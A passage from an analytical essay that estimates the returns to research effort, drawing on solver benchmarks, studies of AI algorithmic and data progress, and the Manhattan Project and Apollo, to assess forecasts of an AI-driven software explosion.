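| 2002–2012 | CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 4.7-fold | 0.15 |
| 2001–2020 | Best old and best new solvers | 50-fold | 0.20 |

The two long comparisons give fairly similar rates, as one would expect if r was constant and effort grew steadily. The two shorter ones suggest a burst of progress around 2000 followed by a much slower decade. The studies used different problems and time limits, so the rates are only roughly comparable.

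In SAT, the largest jump came from a new method. Solvers of the early 1990s tried out values and went back when they hit a contradiction. In the late 1990s, researchers developed solvers that also learn a new condition from each contradiction, so that they avoid repeating it. Fichte and colleagues tested both methods in versions that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. The older method solved six problems on the 1999 computer and four on the 2019 one, so twenty years of hardware did nothing for it. The newer method solved 31 and 98. (Simplifying the problems beforehand helped the older method a lot on the new computer, where it then solved 45.)

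Later solvers still use the newer method. On the 2019 computer, the best solver from 2003 solved 93 problems, MiniSat from 2008 solved 178, and MapleSat19 solved 195. These results rise rapidly and then level off near the test's maximum of 200 problems, which leaves little room to show further progress. On the 1999 computer, where results are far below that maximum, the best result rose gradually from 73 for a 1996 solver to 84 for MiniSat and 106 for a 2016 solver, with no plateau before 2016.

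Progress is usually much less regular on individual problems than in these totals. Grace reproduces solving times collected by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. No solver could finish another until 2003, when one took 99 seconds, and a 2008 solver took 72. A third remained unsolved throughout. Marques-Silva chose the examples to show fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware was used. However, Koch and colleagues describe the same sequence for mixed-integer programs. A better algorithm first makes a problem solvable, steady gains follow, and once the problem is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware.

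A field's average can therefore rise smoothly even when progress on almost every problem comes in jumps and then stops. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point about a benchmark that showed solvers improving steadily for 21 years, faster than Moore's law. It also notes that the head of the company that develops Gurobi designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains.

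### How the choice of problems changes the speed-up

Harder problems almost always show larger gains. In the comparison of CPLEX versions from 1997 and 2002, the average speed-up was 12-fold over all problems and 528-fold over those that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. On linear programs, CPLEX became 2.3 times as fast on average between 1997 and 2001, but more than 20 times as fast on models with over 500,000 constraints. The slowdown in linear programming might therefore have begun later, or been milder, on very large models.

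Some of this pattern is a statistical effect. Merely reordering the rows and columns of a mixed-integer program can greatly change its solving time. The problems that were hardest for an old solver include some on which it was slow by chance, and a new solver will usually do better on those even if it is no better overall. The bias can also go the other way. Grace expects her measure to understate progress because it gives extra weight to problems that happened to be solved quickly in the earlier year.

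Grace's data come from SAT competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011, which used some of the same problems in consecutive contests. The best time fell by 9 per cent a year for problems that at first took less than a second, by 14 per cent for those that took between one and 100 seconds, and by 24 per cent for those that took longer. With the author growth that Erdil and colleagues' estimate implies, these rates give an r of 1.1, 1.8 and 3.3 respectively. Progress also varied by period, with times over all these problems falling by 13 per cent a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36 per cent a year from 2009 to 2011. She doubts that a change of hardware in 2011 explains the whole difference.

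An analyst also has to decide how to score problems that the old solver doesn't finish within the time limit. Koch and colleagues show the effect of this choice on one set of mixed-integer programs by changing the time limit and the penalty for missing it. The last column gives the r implied by each result if effort grew by 0.073 a year for 20 years.

| Time limit | Unsolved problems count as | Measured speed-up | Implied r |
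|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | the time limit | 37 | 2.5 |
| 1 hour | 10 times the limit | 226 | 3.7 |
| 1 hour | 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 5.0 |
| 24 hours | the time limit | 335 | 4.0 |
| 24 hours | 10 times the limit | 1,647 | 5.1 |
| 24 hours | 100 times the limit | 8,125 | 6.2 |

They warn that the penalised figures are not true speed-ups and prefer the 50-fold gain on problems that both groups of solvers could finish. That is a sensible way to measure speed, but it excludes most of the problems that the new solvers made tractable.

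Similar choices probably explain a large disagreement about earlier progress. The 68-fold speed-up between 1991 and 2007 comes from running the first and last versions of CPLEX on about 1,700 problems. Grace compares successive versions on what appears to be the same collection and concludes that speed roughly doubled every year, which would be 65,000-fold over those 16 years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate of 780,000-fold for 1991 to 2015. In the direct comparison, the 1991 version could solve only 15 per cent of the problems within the time limit of about eight hours, so the result leaves out much of the gain. Comparing successive versions avoids most of this problem, but multiplying the gains can compound errors. For any given growth in effort, the 65,000-fold figure gives an r 2.6 times as high as the 68-fold one.

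Analysts of AI must also choose between measuring lower costs and measuring new capabilities. The solver record suggests that r could be several times higher if they measure new capabilities.

### Decades of gradual growth

Grace's survey covers SAT, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (which includes linear and mixed-integer programming) and machine learning. In most of these areas, she found that algorithms contributed from 50% to about 100% as much to progress as hardware did. Progress was fairly smooth from year to year in chess, Go and factoring. This doesn't establish constant returns, because she collected very little data on research effort, and equal progress could have required equal, growing or shrinking effort. She also warns that fast-improving algorithms attract more attention and more benchmarks.

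Mixed-integer programming provides the best evidence for constant returns. Solvers improved by about 20 per cent a year for two decades, and Koch and colleagues report that each release still brought significant gains. But they expect diminishing returns, because each new idea helps a smaller share of problems. No leading solver used graphics chips in 2020, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes continuing gains to their growing use in linear programming. It is hard to say whether these gains count as better software or better hardware.

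None of these fields has had a sudden surge in research. The implied number of authors rose about sixfold in SAT over 21 years and fourfold in linear programming over 20. At those rates, a thousandfold rise would take 80 to 100 years. The closest thing to a surge is the arrival of several Chinese companies since 2019. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that some of their solvers quickly reached the top ranks in standard benchmarks. This shows that new teams can catch up fast when the main ideas are already public, but it doesn't show that they made the whole field advance faster.

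The estimates of λ are too uncertain to support extrapolation beyond the observed range of research inputs. For linear programming, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.22 to 5.8. A thousandfold increase in research effort would multiply the pace of progress by about five at the lower end and by more than 10^17 at the upper end.

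## How the mix of research changes the total

The chess and solver records each follow one kind of program, while AI software efficiency combines many kinds of improvement. Forethought's simulation, for example, includes gains from algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, the tools around a model and techniques for using more computation per answer. Some researchers design network architectures or optimisers (the rules that adjust a network during training), some write the low-level code that keeps chips busy, and others filter web pages or build practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A single r averages over all these different kinds of work.

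That average can change even if the returns to each activity stay the same. Suppose software efficiency is the product of two multipliers, one from better model designs with an r of 0.3 and one from better data with an r of 0.7. If effort on both grows at the same rate, r for the total is their sum, 1.0. If total effort instead rises tenfold while the share spent on data goes from 10 to 50 per cent, effort on data rises 50-fold and effort on designs only 5.6-fold. Better data then raises efficiency about 15-fold (50^0.7) and better designs raise it 1.7-fold (5.6^0.3), for a total of 26-fold. An analyst would read this as an r of 1.4, but r falls back to 1.0 once the shares stop changing.

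Nobody outside the AI companies can currently correct for such shifts. Cunningham and colleagues note that even the composition of experimental compute is unclear, and they ask companies to publish a breakdown by area and over time.

### Costs that add up

Multiplication is the favourable case, because a tenfold gain in either multiplier improves the total tenfold. The arithmetic is much less generous if two processes each use up compute and their costs add. Cunningham and colleagues write this as

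1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, so that 1/A₁ and 1/A₂ are the compute each one needs. The table starts with a cost of 50 for each process and lets AI improve only the second.

| Improvement in the second process | Total cost | Total improvement | Effect of a further 1% gain in the second process |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 2-fold | 75 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
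| 10-fold | 55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 50.5 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| unlimited | 50 | 2 | none |

A tenfold gain in half of the work improves the whole about 1.8-fold, and no gain in that half alone can more than double the whole. Cunningham and colleagues expect a "growth spurt", a burst of progress that stalls unless AI also speeds up the other half.

Their model can be combined with the simplest feedback loop, in which research effort grows in proportion to A. Let q be the share of total cost that comes from the process AI is improving. Growth in total efficiency then speeds up only while

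q × (1 + λ) > 1 + β

If AI improves everything, q is one and the condition for acceleration is again that λ exceeds β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2, above the usual threshold of 1, but the process AI improves must also account for more than 75 per cent of the cost (q > 0.75). If that process starts at 90 per cent of the cost, acceleration can continue until the total has improved 2.5-fold, and the total can improve at most tenfold. If it starts at half the cost, acceleration never begins unless λ is above one.

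AI will probably speed up some kinds of research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger boosts where checking results takes fewer resources, so AI would help more with making a finished model cheaper to run than with designing architectures. The model slightly understates progress by holding the neglected process fixed. Human researchers would continue to improve that process, so total progress would slow towards their pace, not to zero.

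Some research activities also have their own ceiling, far below any overall efficiency limit. If the code that carries out a network's arithmetic already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, further optimisation can at most double its speed. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the same point about lower-precision arithmetic, which cannot use less than one bit per number. Its author guesses that such optimisations might improve a hasty first implementation 20-fold, and that a threefold improvement might still be available many months later, but does not believe that the gains can keep compounding.

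In practice, the work of raising utilisation never ends, because new chips and bigger clusters lower it again. But forecasters usually imagine the feedback loop running on fixed hardware, where engineers would eventually run out of such gains.

The same essay splits the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from optimisations and 8-fold from better data. Its author has never trained a language model and presents the split as a rough sanity check, so the figures are weak evidence. But there are now experiments on two of the four factors.

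### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They changed one component of a small modern transformer at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions (the formulas that artificial neurons apply), ways of encoding word order, normalisation (which keeps signals within a stable range), learning-rate schedules, and optimisers.

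Most of these changes gave less than a twofold improvement, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from the older LSTM design to transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

That is far below 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. Ten times as much compute cut the avoidable part of the loss by about 19 per cent in the transformer but only 14 per cent in the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage widens as training runs grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the fitted lines to the largest training runs of 2017 gives a ratio of 77.

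In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. This change, too, matters more in larger runs. At the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7-fold to the corrected rule and 2.6-fold to everything else they counted, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a log scale, the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88 per cent of that total. A further factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and better data may be part of it.

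The yearly rate of improvement depends heavily on the scale of the models measured. Frontier models improved 3,360-fold over 11 years, or about 2.1-fold a year. Models trained with 10^16 operations, about a millionth of a large run in 2023, improved only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues quote somewhat higher yearly figures from the same research, 2.5-fold at the frontier and 1.5-fold at small scale. With either pair of figures, small models improved about 40 per cent as fast as frontier models on a log scale. If r were 1 at the frontier, the same research effort would give an r of about 0.4 for small models.

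The frontier figure is uncertain because the experiments were very small and, as Ho points out in Epoch AI's survey, their results have to be extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference between the two slopes is up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all of these variations.

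It may even be understated, because Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text activates only part of the network, as a constant twofold gain, a figure they took from other research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold for large runs, and both find that it grows with compute.

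### If training runs stop growing

Gundlach and colleagues quantify the effect of the baseline. If a company trained the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more compute each time, and invented nothing, its software efficiency would appear to grow by 63 per cent a year against an LSTM but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The apparent growth against the LSTM would stop if the company's compute stopped growing.

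Estimates of r that use frontier data may therefore include gains that came from bigger training runs rather than from research. Forethought calculates the size of this error from figures in an earlier version of the same study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the actual growth in training compute, but would have risen 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about seven months to about 13. For the same research effort, r would be about half as large, and the 0.96 that Ho and Whitfill calculated for OpenAI would become 0.49. Even 0.49 may be too high for predicting future progress, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from a single change, the move to transformers.

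This is a separate problem from a shortage of compute for experiments. Ho knows of no model of the feedback loop that explicitly treats larger training runs as a source of software progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) does let spending on compute contribute to algorithmic progress, though. In its model, slower growth in compute also slows software, and AI research cannot produce a singularity by software alone. That is an assumption of the model, not a finding from data. One reader concluded in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* that an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely or would be quite slow. Ho leans the same way, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance that software improves by five orders of magnitude within a year.

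Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that work especially well at large scale because compute was growing, which made those methods the most useful. Researchers would then have had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. University groups with few chips already do some of this work, and AI researchers limited to fixed hardware might do much more.

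The 31-fold gain in the NanoGPT speedrun, on a small model and fixed chips, somewhat supports the reply. But the gain is in training time, so it includes chip-level savings, which have an upper limit. The slower progress of small models over the decade counts somewhat against the reply, since many people had only small budgets and good reason to make the most of them.

An explosion on fixed hardware could still start with a large amount of hardware. Forethought's notes, like Davidson's deduction for the loss of new scales, assume that larger training runs open up new pools of improvements. The pool at today's scale is newer and less explored than the one at 10^18 operations, and nobody knows how many improvements it holds. An explosion that began after training runs had reached 10^32 operations might find many improvements that do not work at 10^27. The importance of scale could therefore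 lower a forecast, because past progress at constant compute was slower than it looked. It could also raise the forecast, because past progress is then a poorer guide to what remains.

Forecasters also disagree about whether researchers need large runs to discover such methods or only to benefit from them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that the most effective innovations of the Chinese company DeepSeek work best at scale. A commenter on the LessWrong version called the first claim false, saying that researchers first developed the three largest advances on the list at tiny scale. The two views can both be partly right, since a small experiment can produce an idea but understate its value, as happened with the transformer.

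### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. The two have nearly the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes this to its training data, which are larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence, and proposes testing this by training old and new designs on old and new data with equal compute.

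In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from 2019 data to 2025 data improved scores as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and moving from GPT-2's recipe to a 2025 recipe improved them as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Data accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain on a log scale.

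The two gains multiply to 44-fold, but the combined improvement that Patel and Han report, 1.57-fold a year, compounds to only 15-fold over the six years. They consider the two sources mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. But the gains seem to overlap substantially when measured in compute, as the architectural changes did. Multiplying separate estimates of each activity's contribution will overstate the total.

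Data quality probably matters less for frontier models than for small ones. A small model has little capacity, so bad pages harm it, whereas a large model can train on many of them with little harm. Forethought cites research claiming that, with enough compute, not filtering the data works best. Gundlach and colleagues mention a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 operations in which most older web datasets were within threefold of one another, although the team behind it claimed a tenfold improvement for its own new dataset. Much research on models also makes large runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory, and this work would show no benefit in a test on small models.

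The returns to research depend more on the kind of data than on the total. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from one public archive of web pages, and the gains from better selection from a fixed stock must run out. If better selection supplied two thirds of the growth and nothing replaced it, an r of 0.96 would fall to about 0.33. Moving the researchers who had worked on selection to other work would give a one-time gain.

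Cunningham and colleagues agree that filtering looks like a one-time boost. They expect more from the data used after pretraining, such as expert examples and practice tasks for reinforcement learning, because companies can commission more of these and AI systems could help design them. Similarly, Greenblatt says many past gains look like changes that automated researchers could simply try out. Ho adds that better practice tasks might drive progress while reducing the need for larger training runs, which would weaken the argument from scale.

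Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Millidge draws the opposite conclusion from the same spending on data. He argues that if companies must pay experts to write examples for every skill, their models still lack the learning ability a general AI would need, and that paying for all of human knowledge this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

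### New activities in place of old ones

If one research activity stops producing gains, the total does not fall as long as another replaces it in time. A reader of Epoch AI's survey observed that, over the last five years, a new source of progress had appeared whenever a slowdown seemed likely. Progress came first from pretraining, then from data from human ratings, then from practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and then from reasoning models, which think for longer before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though they cost much more to run.

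Millidge saw signs of the same pattern within algorithms. By his account, companies mostly enlarged their models and improved their data from 2022 to 2024, while the core methods hardly changed. By mid-2025 they were adopting new forms of attention and a new optimiser, and he thought such work might become the main source of progress as the easy gains from data slowed.

Renewal of this kind can produce a constant r even if every single activity dries up. Suppose that each activity improves software G-fold before it is exhausted, and that the next one opens only when research effort has risen H-fold. Over many rounds,

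r = ln G ÷ ln H

If each activity brings a tenfold gain, r is 1.7 when effort must rise fourfold to open the next one, 1.0 when it must rise tenfold, and 0.68 when it must rise 30-fold. A long, smooth record would not show this dependence on new activities. A forecaster who extends it is assuming that activities nobody has thought of yet will keep arriving, and the reader's list contains only four past cases from which to judge how often they do.

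The formula also assumes that research effort opens the next activity, but reinforcement learning suggests otherwise. The method rewards a model for solving problems, so it needs a model that is already fairly capable. Ho thinks that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2. If larger training runs are what open new activities, a thousandfold increase in AI labour on fixed chips would quickly exhaust the existing activities and leave no new ones to work on. But reinforcement learning depends on a model's capability rather than its size, and better software can make a model more capable without making it larger, so the loop might open new activities itself. Forethought thinks it rather likely that reinforcement learning works better at scale, but acknowledges in its notes that there is no conclusive evidence.

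The reader who described the pattern did not expect it to sustain a software explosion. The reader argued that many of the newer activities are already approaching diminishing returns, and that by the time AI can do the research, companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on practice tasks for every kind of office work. AI systems would then be taking over activities that people had already explored at great expense. Stockfish is a small precedent for a brief renewal. Its progress sped up after it adopted a neural network, but only for about a year on the independent ratings.

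## Crash programmes: Manhattan, Apollo and less famous surges

Research effort in chess, solvers and machine learning has mostly grown gradually, which makes λ hard to estimate. Crash programmes should provide better evidence, because the pace of progress ought to change when a government suddenly multiplies the people and money devoted to a problem. The usual examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed the first people on the Moon. Both reached their goals quickly, but nobody has the number needed to turn that speed into a value for λ.

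### The Manhattan Project

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) traces the project's workforce using a once-secret personnel report. The bomb existed only on paper in late 1942, but by June 1944 the project employed 125,310 people. The spending figures below come from the official history by Hewlett and Anderson, as quoted in a reader's comment on the article.

| Period | Spending ($ million) | Milestones |
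|---|---|---|
| August to December 1942 | 16 | First controlled chain reaction (December) |
| 1943 | 345 | Plants under construction at Oak Ridge and Hanford |
| 1944 | 939 | Workforce peaks (June), monthly spending peaks (August) |
| January to July 1945 | 411 | First test explosion (16 July) |

The 58-fold rise in spending between 1942 and 1944 means little, because the project started from almost nothing and has no natural baseline. The first row covers only five months of spending, $15 million of which was a single transfer to the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that funded wartime research. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, which was 55 times the figure for January 1943, 125 times that for December 1942, and about 4,600 times that for September 1942.

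The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making bomb material at once. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one plant enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion and another by electromagnetic separation, while reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) puts the cost of the gaseous diffusion plant at $512 million and that of the electromagnetic plant at $478 million. Together the two plants accounted for more than half of the project's spending up to the end of 1945.

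Pursuing parallel routes insures against the failure of any one of them, but with diminishing returns. If each route independently had a 50 per cent chance of working in time, two routes would give a 75 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, and three would give about 88 per cent. Each extra route would cost as much as the last but add half as much to the chance of success.

Other work had to be done in sequence. Construction crews at both sites took about a year to reach full strength, and the plants could not produce material until they were built. To save time, the managers skipped the pilot plants that normally come between a laboratory and a factory. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the result as intermittent shutdowns and "endless troubleshooting". The shortcut still worked, since the bombing of Hiroshima came only two and a half years after the laboratory research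 of early 1943.

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked 13 months before the first bomb test, and its monthly spending peaked 11 months before. Much of the decline came from construction ending. But the project's managers badly wanted a bomb sooner and had the money to hire, so more staff probably would not have sped up the remaining steps much.

### Apollo

Apollo is better documented. *A new accounting for Apollo* (Dreier) reconstructs the programme's yearly spending from budget documents. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) gives the workforce of NASA and its contractors each June, when the fiscal year ended, but these figures include staff working on projects unrelated to Apollo.

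| Fiscal year | Apollo spending ($ million) | Of which construction | NASA and contractor staff | Scientists and engineers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 57 | 0 | 46,700 | 10,800 |
| 1961 | 299 | 53 | 75,000 | 18,400 |
| 1962 | 881 | 252 | 139,200 | 33,200 |
| 1963 | 2,001 | 561 | 248,300 | 59,200 |
| 1964 | 3,173 | 638 | 379,600 | 81,200 |
| 1965 | 3,197 | 215 | 411,000 | 86,100 |
| 1966 | 3,334 | 29 | 396,000 | 91,700 |
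| 1967 | 3,375 | 45 | 309,100 | 79,300 |

Apollo's spending rose 59-fold from 1960 to its peak in 1967, or 11-fold from 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing. NASA's total staff rose only 8.8-fold, and the number of scientists and engineers 8.5-fold. Apollo's budget grew much faster than NASA's workforce because the programme started small inside an agency that already employed thousands of people.

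Even the increase in staff overstates the growth in research. NASA began by absorbing existing teams, including all 8,000 employees of an older aeronautics agency and about 5,000 people who had built rockets for the Army under Wernher von Braun. When von Braun's team moved, the staff of NASA's Marshall centre grew from 370 to 5,367 within six months, but almost all of the added staff had already been working on rockets.

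Apollo was also less sudden than its reputation suggests. The number of scientists and engineers working on it grew by 43 per cent a year between 1960 and 1966, and by 80 per cent (1.8-fold) in the fastest year. OpenAI's headcount grew faster than that through ordinary hiring, at 2.3-fold a year.

NASA did as much of Apollo's work as it could in parallel. Different companies built the stages of the Saturn V, the spacecraft and the lunar lander while astronauts practised rendezvous in orbit in a separate programme, Gemini, and robotic probes mapped the Moon. In 1962 and 1963, NASA spent more than a quarter of Apollo's money on construction. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that 90 per cent of NASA's spending on new facilities that decade came before 1966.

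Apollo's flights, however, had to be made in sequence. The first Saturn rocket flew in October 1961, and the much larger Saturn V in November 1967. Astronauts circled the Moon in December 1968 and landed in July 1969, four years after total staff peaked. A fire that killed three astronauts in January 1967 delayed the crewed flights by well over a year, even though spending was at its highest then.

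Coordination became a large job in itself. According to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*, NASA's procurement actions rose from about 44,000 in 1960 to almost 300,000 in 1965, and groups within the agency disagreed over priorities and competed for resources. Such friction is one reason to expect a λ below one, but these figures are not enough to estimate how far below.

### Reading λ from a surge

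The Jones law shows what else one would need to know. Written as a rate of change, it reads

dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A can stand for any technology that research improves. Collecting the powers of A on one side and adding up over time gives, for an advance from level A₀ to level A₁,

total of E^λ over the whole period = (A₁^β − A₀^β) ÷ (θβ)

The right side depends only on where the work starts and where it ends. A fast programme and a slow one with the same goal must therefore reach the same total, and β drops out of the comparison. If effort is constant within each programme,

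λ = ln(slow time ÷ fast time) ÷ ln(fast effort ÷ slow effort)

If a government hypothetically raised effort 100-fold and finished in 5 years a task that would otherwise have taken 25, λ would be ln 5 ÷ ln 100, or 0.35. The table varies only the assumed 25 years.

| Supposed time without the surge | Implied λ | Speed-up from a thousandfold rise in effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.15 | 2.8-fold |
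| 15 years | 0.24 | 5.2-fold |
| 25 years | 0.35 | 11-fold |
| 50 years | 0.50 | 32-fold |
| 100 years | 0.65 | 89-fold |

Historians could defend any of these times for a technology that did not yet exist. The estimate of λ depends about as much on the size of the surge. If effort had risen only tenfold, the assumed 25 years would imply a λ of 0.70.

The same method works with the actual figures for Apollo. The fiscal years 1962 to 1969 ran from July 1961 to June 1969, which is almost exactly the time between Kennedy's speech and the landing. For any λ, one can add up E^λ over those eight years and ask when the total would have been reached with effort held at its 1961 level. (For staff, the calculation averages the June figures at the start and end of each year and assumes no change in the last one.)

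| λ | Landing date with spending held at its 1961 level | Landing date with scientists and engineers held at their 1961 number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1969 | 1969 |
| 0.3 | 1976 | 1973 |
| 0.5 | 1985 | 1976 |
| 0.7 | 1998 | 1981 |
| 1 | 2033 | 1990 |

None of these dates is implausible enough to rule out the λ it implies. Someone convinced that Americans would have landed on the Moon in 1985 without Apollo would infer a λ of 0.5 from spending but more than 0.8 from staff. For a thousandfold surge, a λ of 0.5 implies a 32-fold speed-up, while a λ above 0.8 implies a speed-up of more than 250-fold.

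The spending column is also biased towards late dates, because much of the money bought rockets and launch pads. An agency with an eleventh of the budget needs eleven times as long to pay for a given rocket, regardless of how research responds to effort. The 2033 in the last row is the year by which the 1961 budget, repeated every year, would have covered the actual cost.

The baseline problem is worse for the Manhattan Project. With λ = 0.5, the first test would have come in 1955 if spending had stayed at its January 1943 level, and in 1962 if it had stayed at its December 1942 level.

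A slower Apollo may never have been an option. Before Kennedy's speech, NASA was unsure of support for anything beyond Mercury, its first crewed programme, and the Bureau of the Budget had refused to approve NASA's later plans. Without the surge, Congress might not have funded a landing in the twentieth century, and that outcome would be evidence about politics rather than λ.

Other countries and later decades offer only rough comparisons. Wellerstein mentions estimates that the Soviet bomb project used about 600,000 people, against roughly 485,000 for the American one up to August 1945. The two workforces are too close in size to show the effect of more effort, and the Soviet scientists also had stolen plans. Dreier compares the Saturn V with the Space Launch System, a large NASA rocket developed on a flat budget. In 2019 dollars, the Saturn V had received $60 billion by the same point in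 its development, against $17.5 billion for the newer rocket, which had not yet flown. The rocket with less money progressed more slowly, but its engineers also had half a century of experience to draw on and a different rocket to build, so both A₀ and A₁ had changed.

### Surges without a finish line

People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked. A list of crash programmes drawn from memory will leave out most of those that failed, so it probably exaggerates what a surge of effort usually achieves. Public spending on medical research provides cases that can be counted whether or not they succeeded.

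The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most basic biomedical research in the United States, rose from $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2009). In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied how the increase affected researchers. A coalition in Congress had wanted to double the budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. From 2003 the Bush administration held the budget roughly level in cash terms while costs rose. By 2009 the NIH were on course to spend 13.4 per cent less on biomedical research than five years earlier.

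Freeman and Van Reenen found substantial adjustment problems. Laboratories that had expanded to use the new grants then had a lower chance of renewing them. The people hurt most were those who had trained during the boom and looked for work after it. When an agency cuts the number of awards, researchers submit more proposals, which overloads the reviewers. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend that governments set a target for research spending as a share of national income and approach it smoothly.

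These findings concern careers and the running of laboratories. They do not show whether medicine advanced faster, which would be hard to detect. A 1.9-fold rise in effort multiplies the pace of progress by 1.2 if λ is 0.3 and by 1.6 if λ is 0.7. Medical research often takes longer than a funding cycle to produce results, so much of any acceleration would have appeared after the surge, mixed with the effects of the squeeze. Some of the money may also have gone into higher costs per project instead of more research, in which case effort rose less than 1.9-fold.

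The "war on cancer", which President Nixon began by signing the National Cancer Act in 1971, had no endpoint comparable to Apollo's Moon landing. Freeman and Van Reenen list it among the smaller bursts of funding for particular goals. The lack of a general cure after half a century of extra effort could mean that λ is low, or that the goal was much further away than the programme's supporters thought. We cannot use the formula for λ to distinguish these explanations without a finishing date and a slower programme for comparison.

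In the two kinds of cancer that Bloom and colleagues studied, research productivity did not start to fall until the mid-1980s, which is slight evidence that the new money did not immediately exceed what the field could use productively. However, some of the early gains may come from research done before 1971, and the later decline could reflect harder problems as easily as duplicated work.

### What surges left behind

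Economists have studied wartime and space-race research with better methods than comparing dates, but to answer other questions. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, collected data on every invention that OSRD funded during the Second World War. They found that this research led to clusters of technology firms across the United States, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. NBER, which published the study, also describes a surge in patents during the war in its summary, *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*.

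Part of the return to a surge can therefore arrive decades later, and a λ calculated from wartime results alone would miss it. The clusters also resemble what Trammell calls parallelization technology, because they allowed more researchers to work together usefully. In his model, that would raise the maximum useful effort in the next surge, though it would have done little for the surge that created them.

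Gross and Sampat also found a lasting shift in American invention towards the technologies that OSRD had funded. Some of the growth in those fields may have come at the expense of others, as inventors moved to where the money and colleagues were. The results are good evidence that a large programme can redirect research for a generation, but weaker evidence about how much it adds to total invention.

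The benefits of space research spread less widely. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) estimated its effect on manufacturing. NASA might have given contracts to places that were about to grow anyway, so Kantor and Whalley needed a source of variation unrelated to local prospects. According to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, they used declassified CIA documents to work out which industries in which counties specialised in space-related technology before the space race began. They followed these industries from 1947 to 1992.

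Research by NASA contractors raised output, employment and investment in space-related industries, but Kantor and Whalley describe the effects on the economy as a whole as modest. Kantor said in a statement from Florida State University (2026) that the outcomes were "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume".

The manufacturing result is not evidence of a low λ in rocketry, because manufacturing output does not measure progress towards the Moon. Research effort could strongly speed up progress in a programme's own field while adding little elsewhere. But the result does count against using Apollo to argue that concentrated research effort speeds up technology in general.

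### How an AI surge would differ

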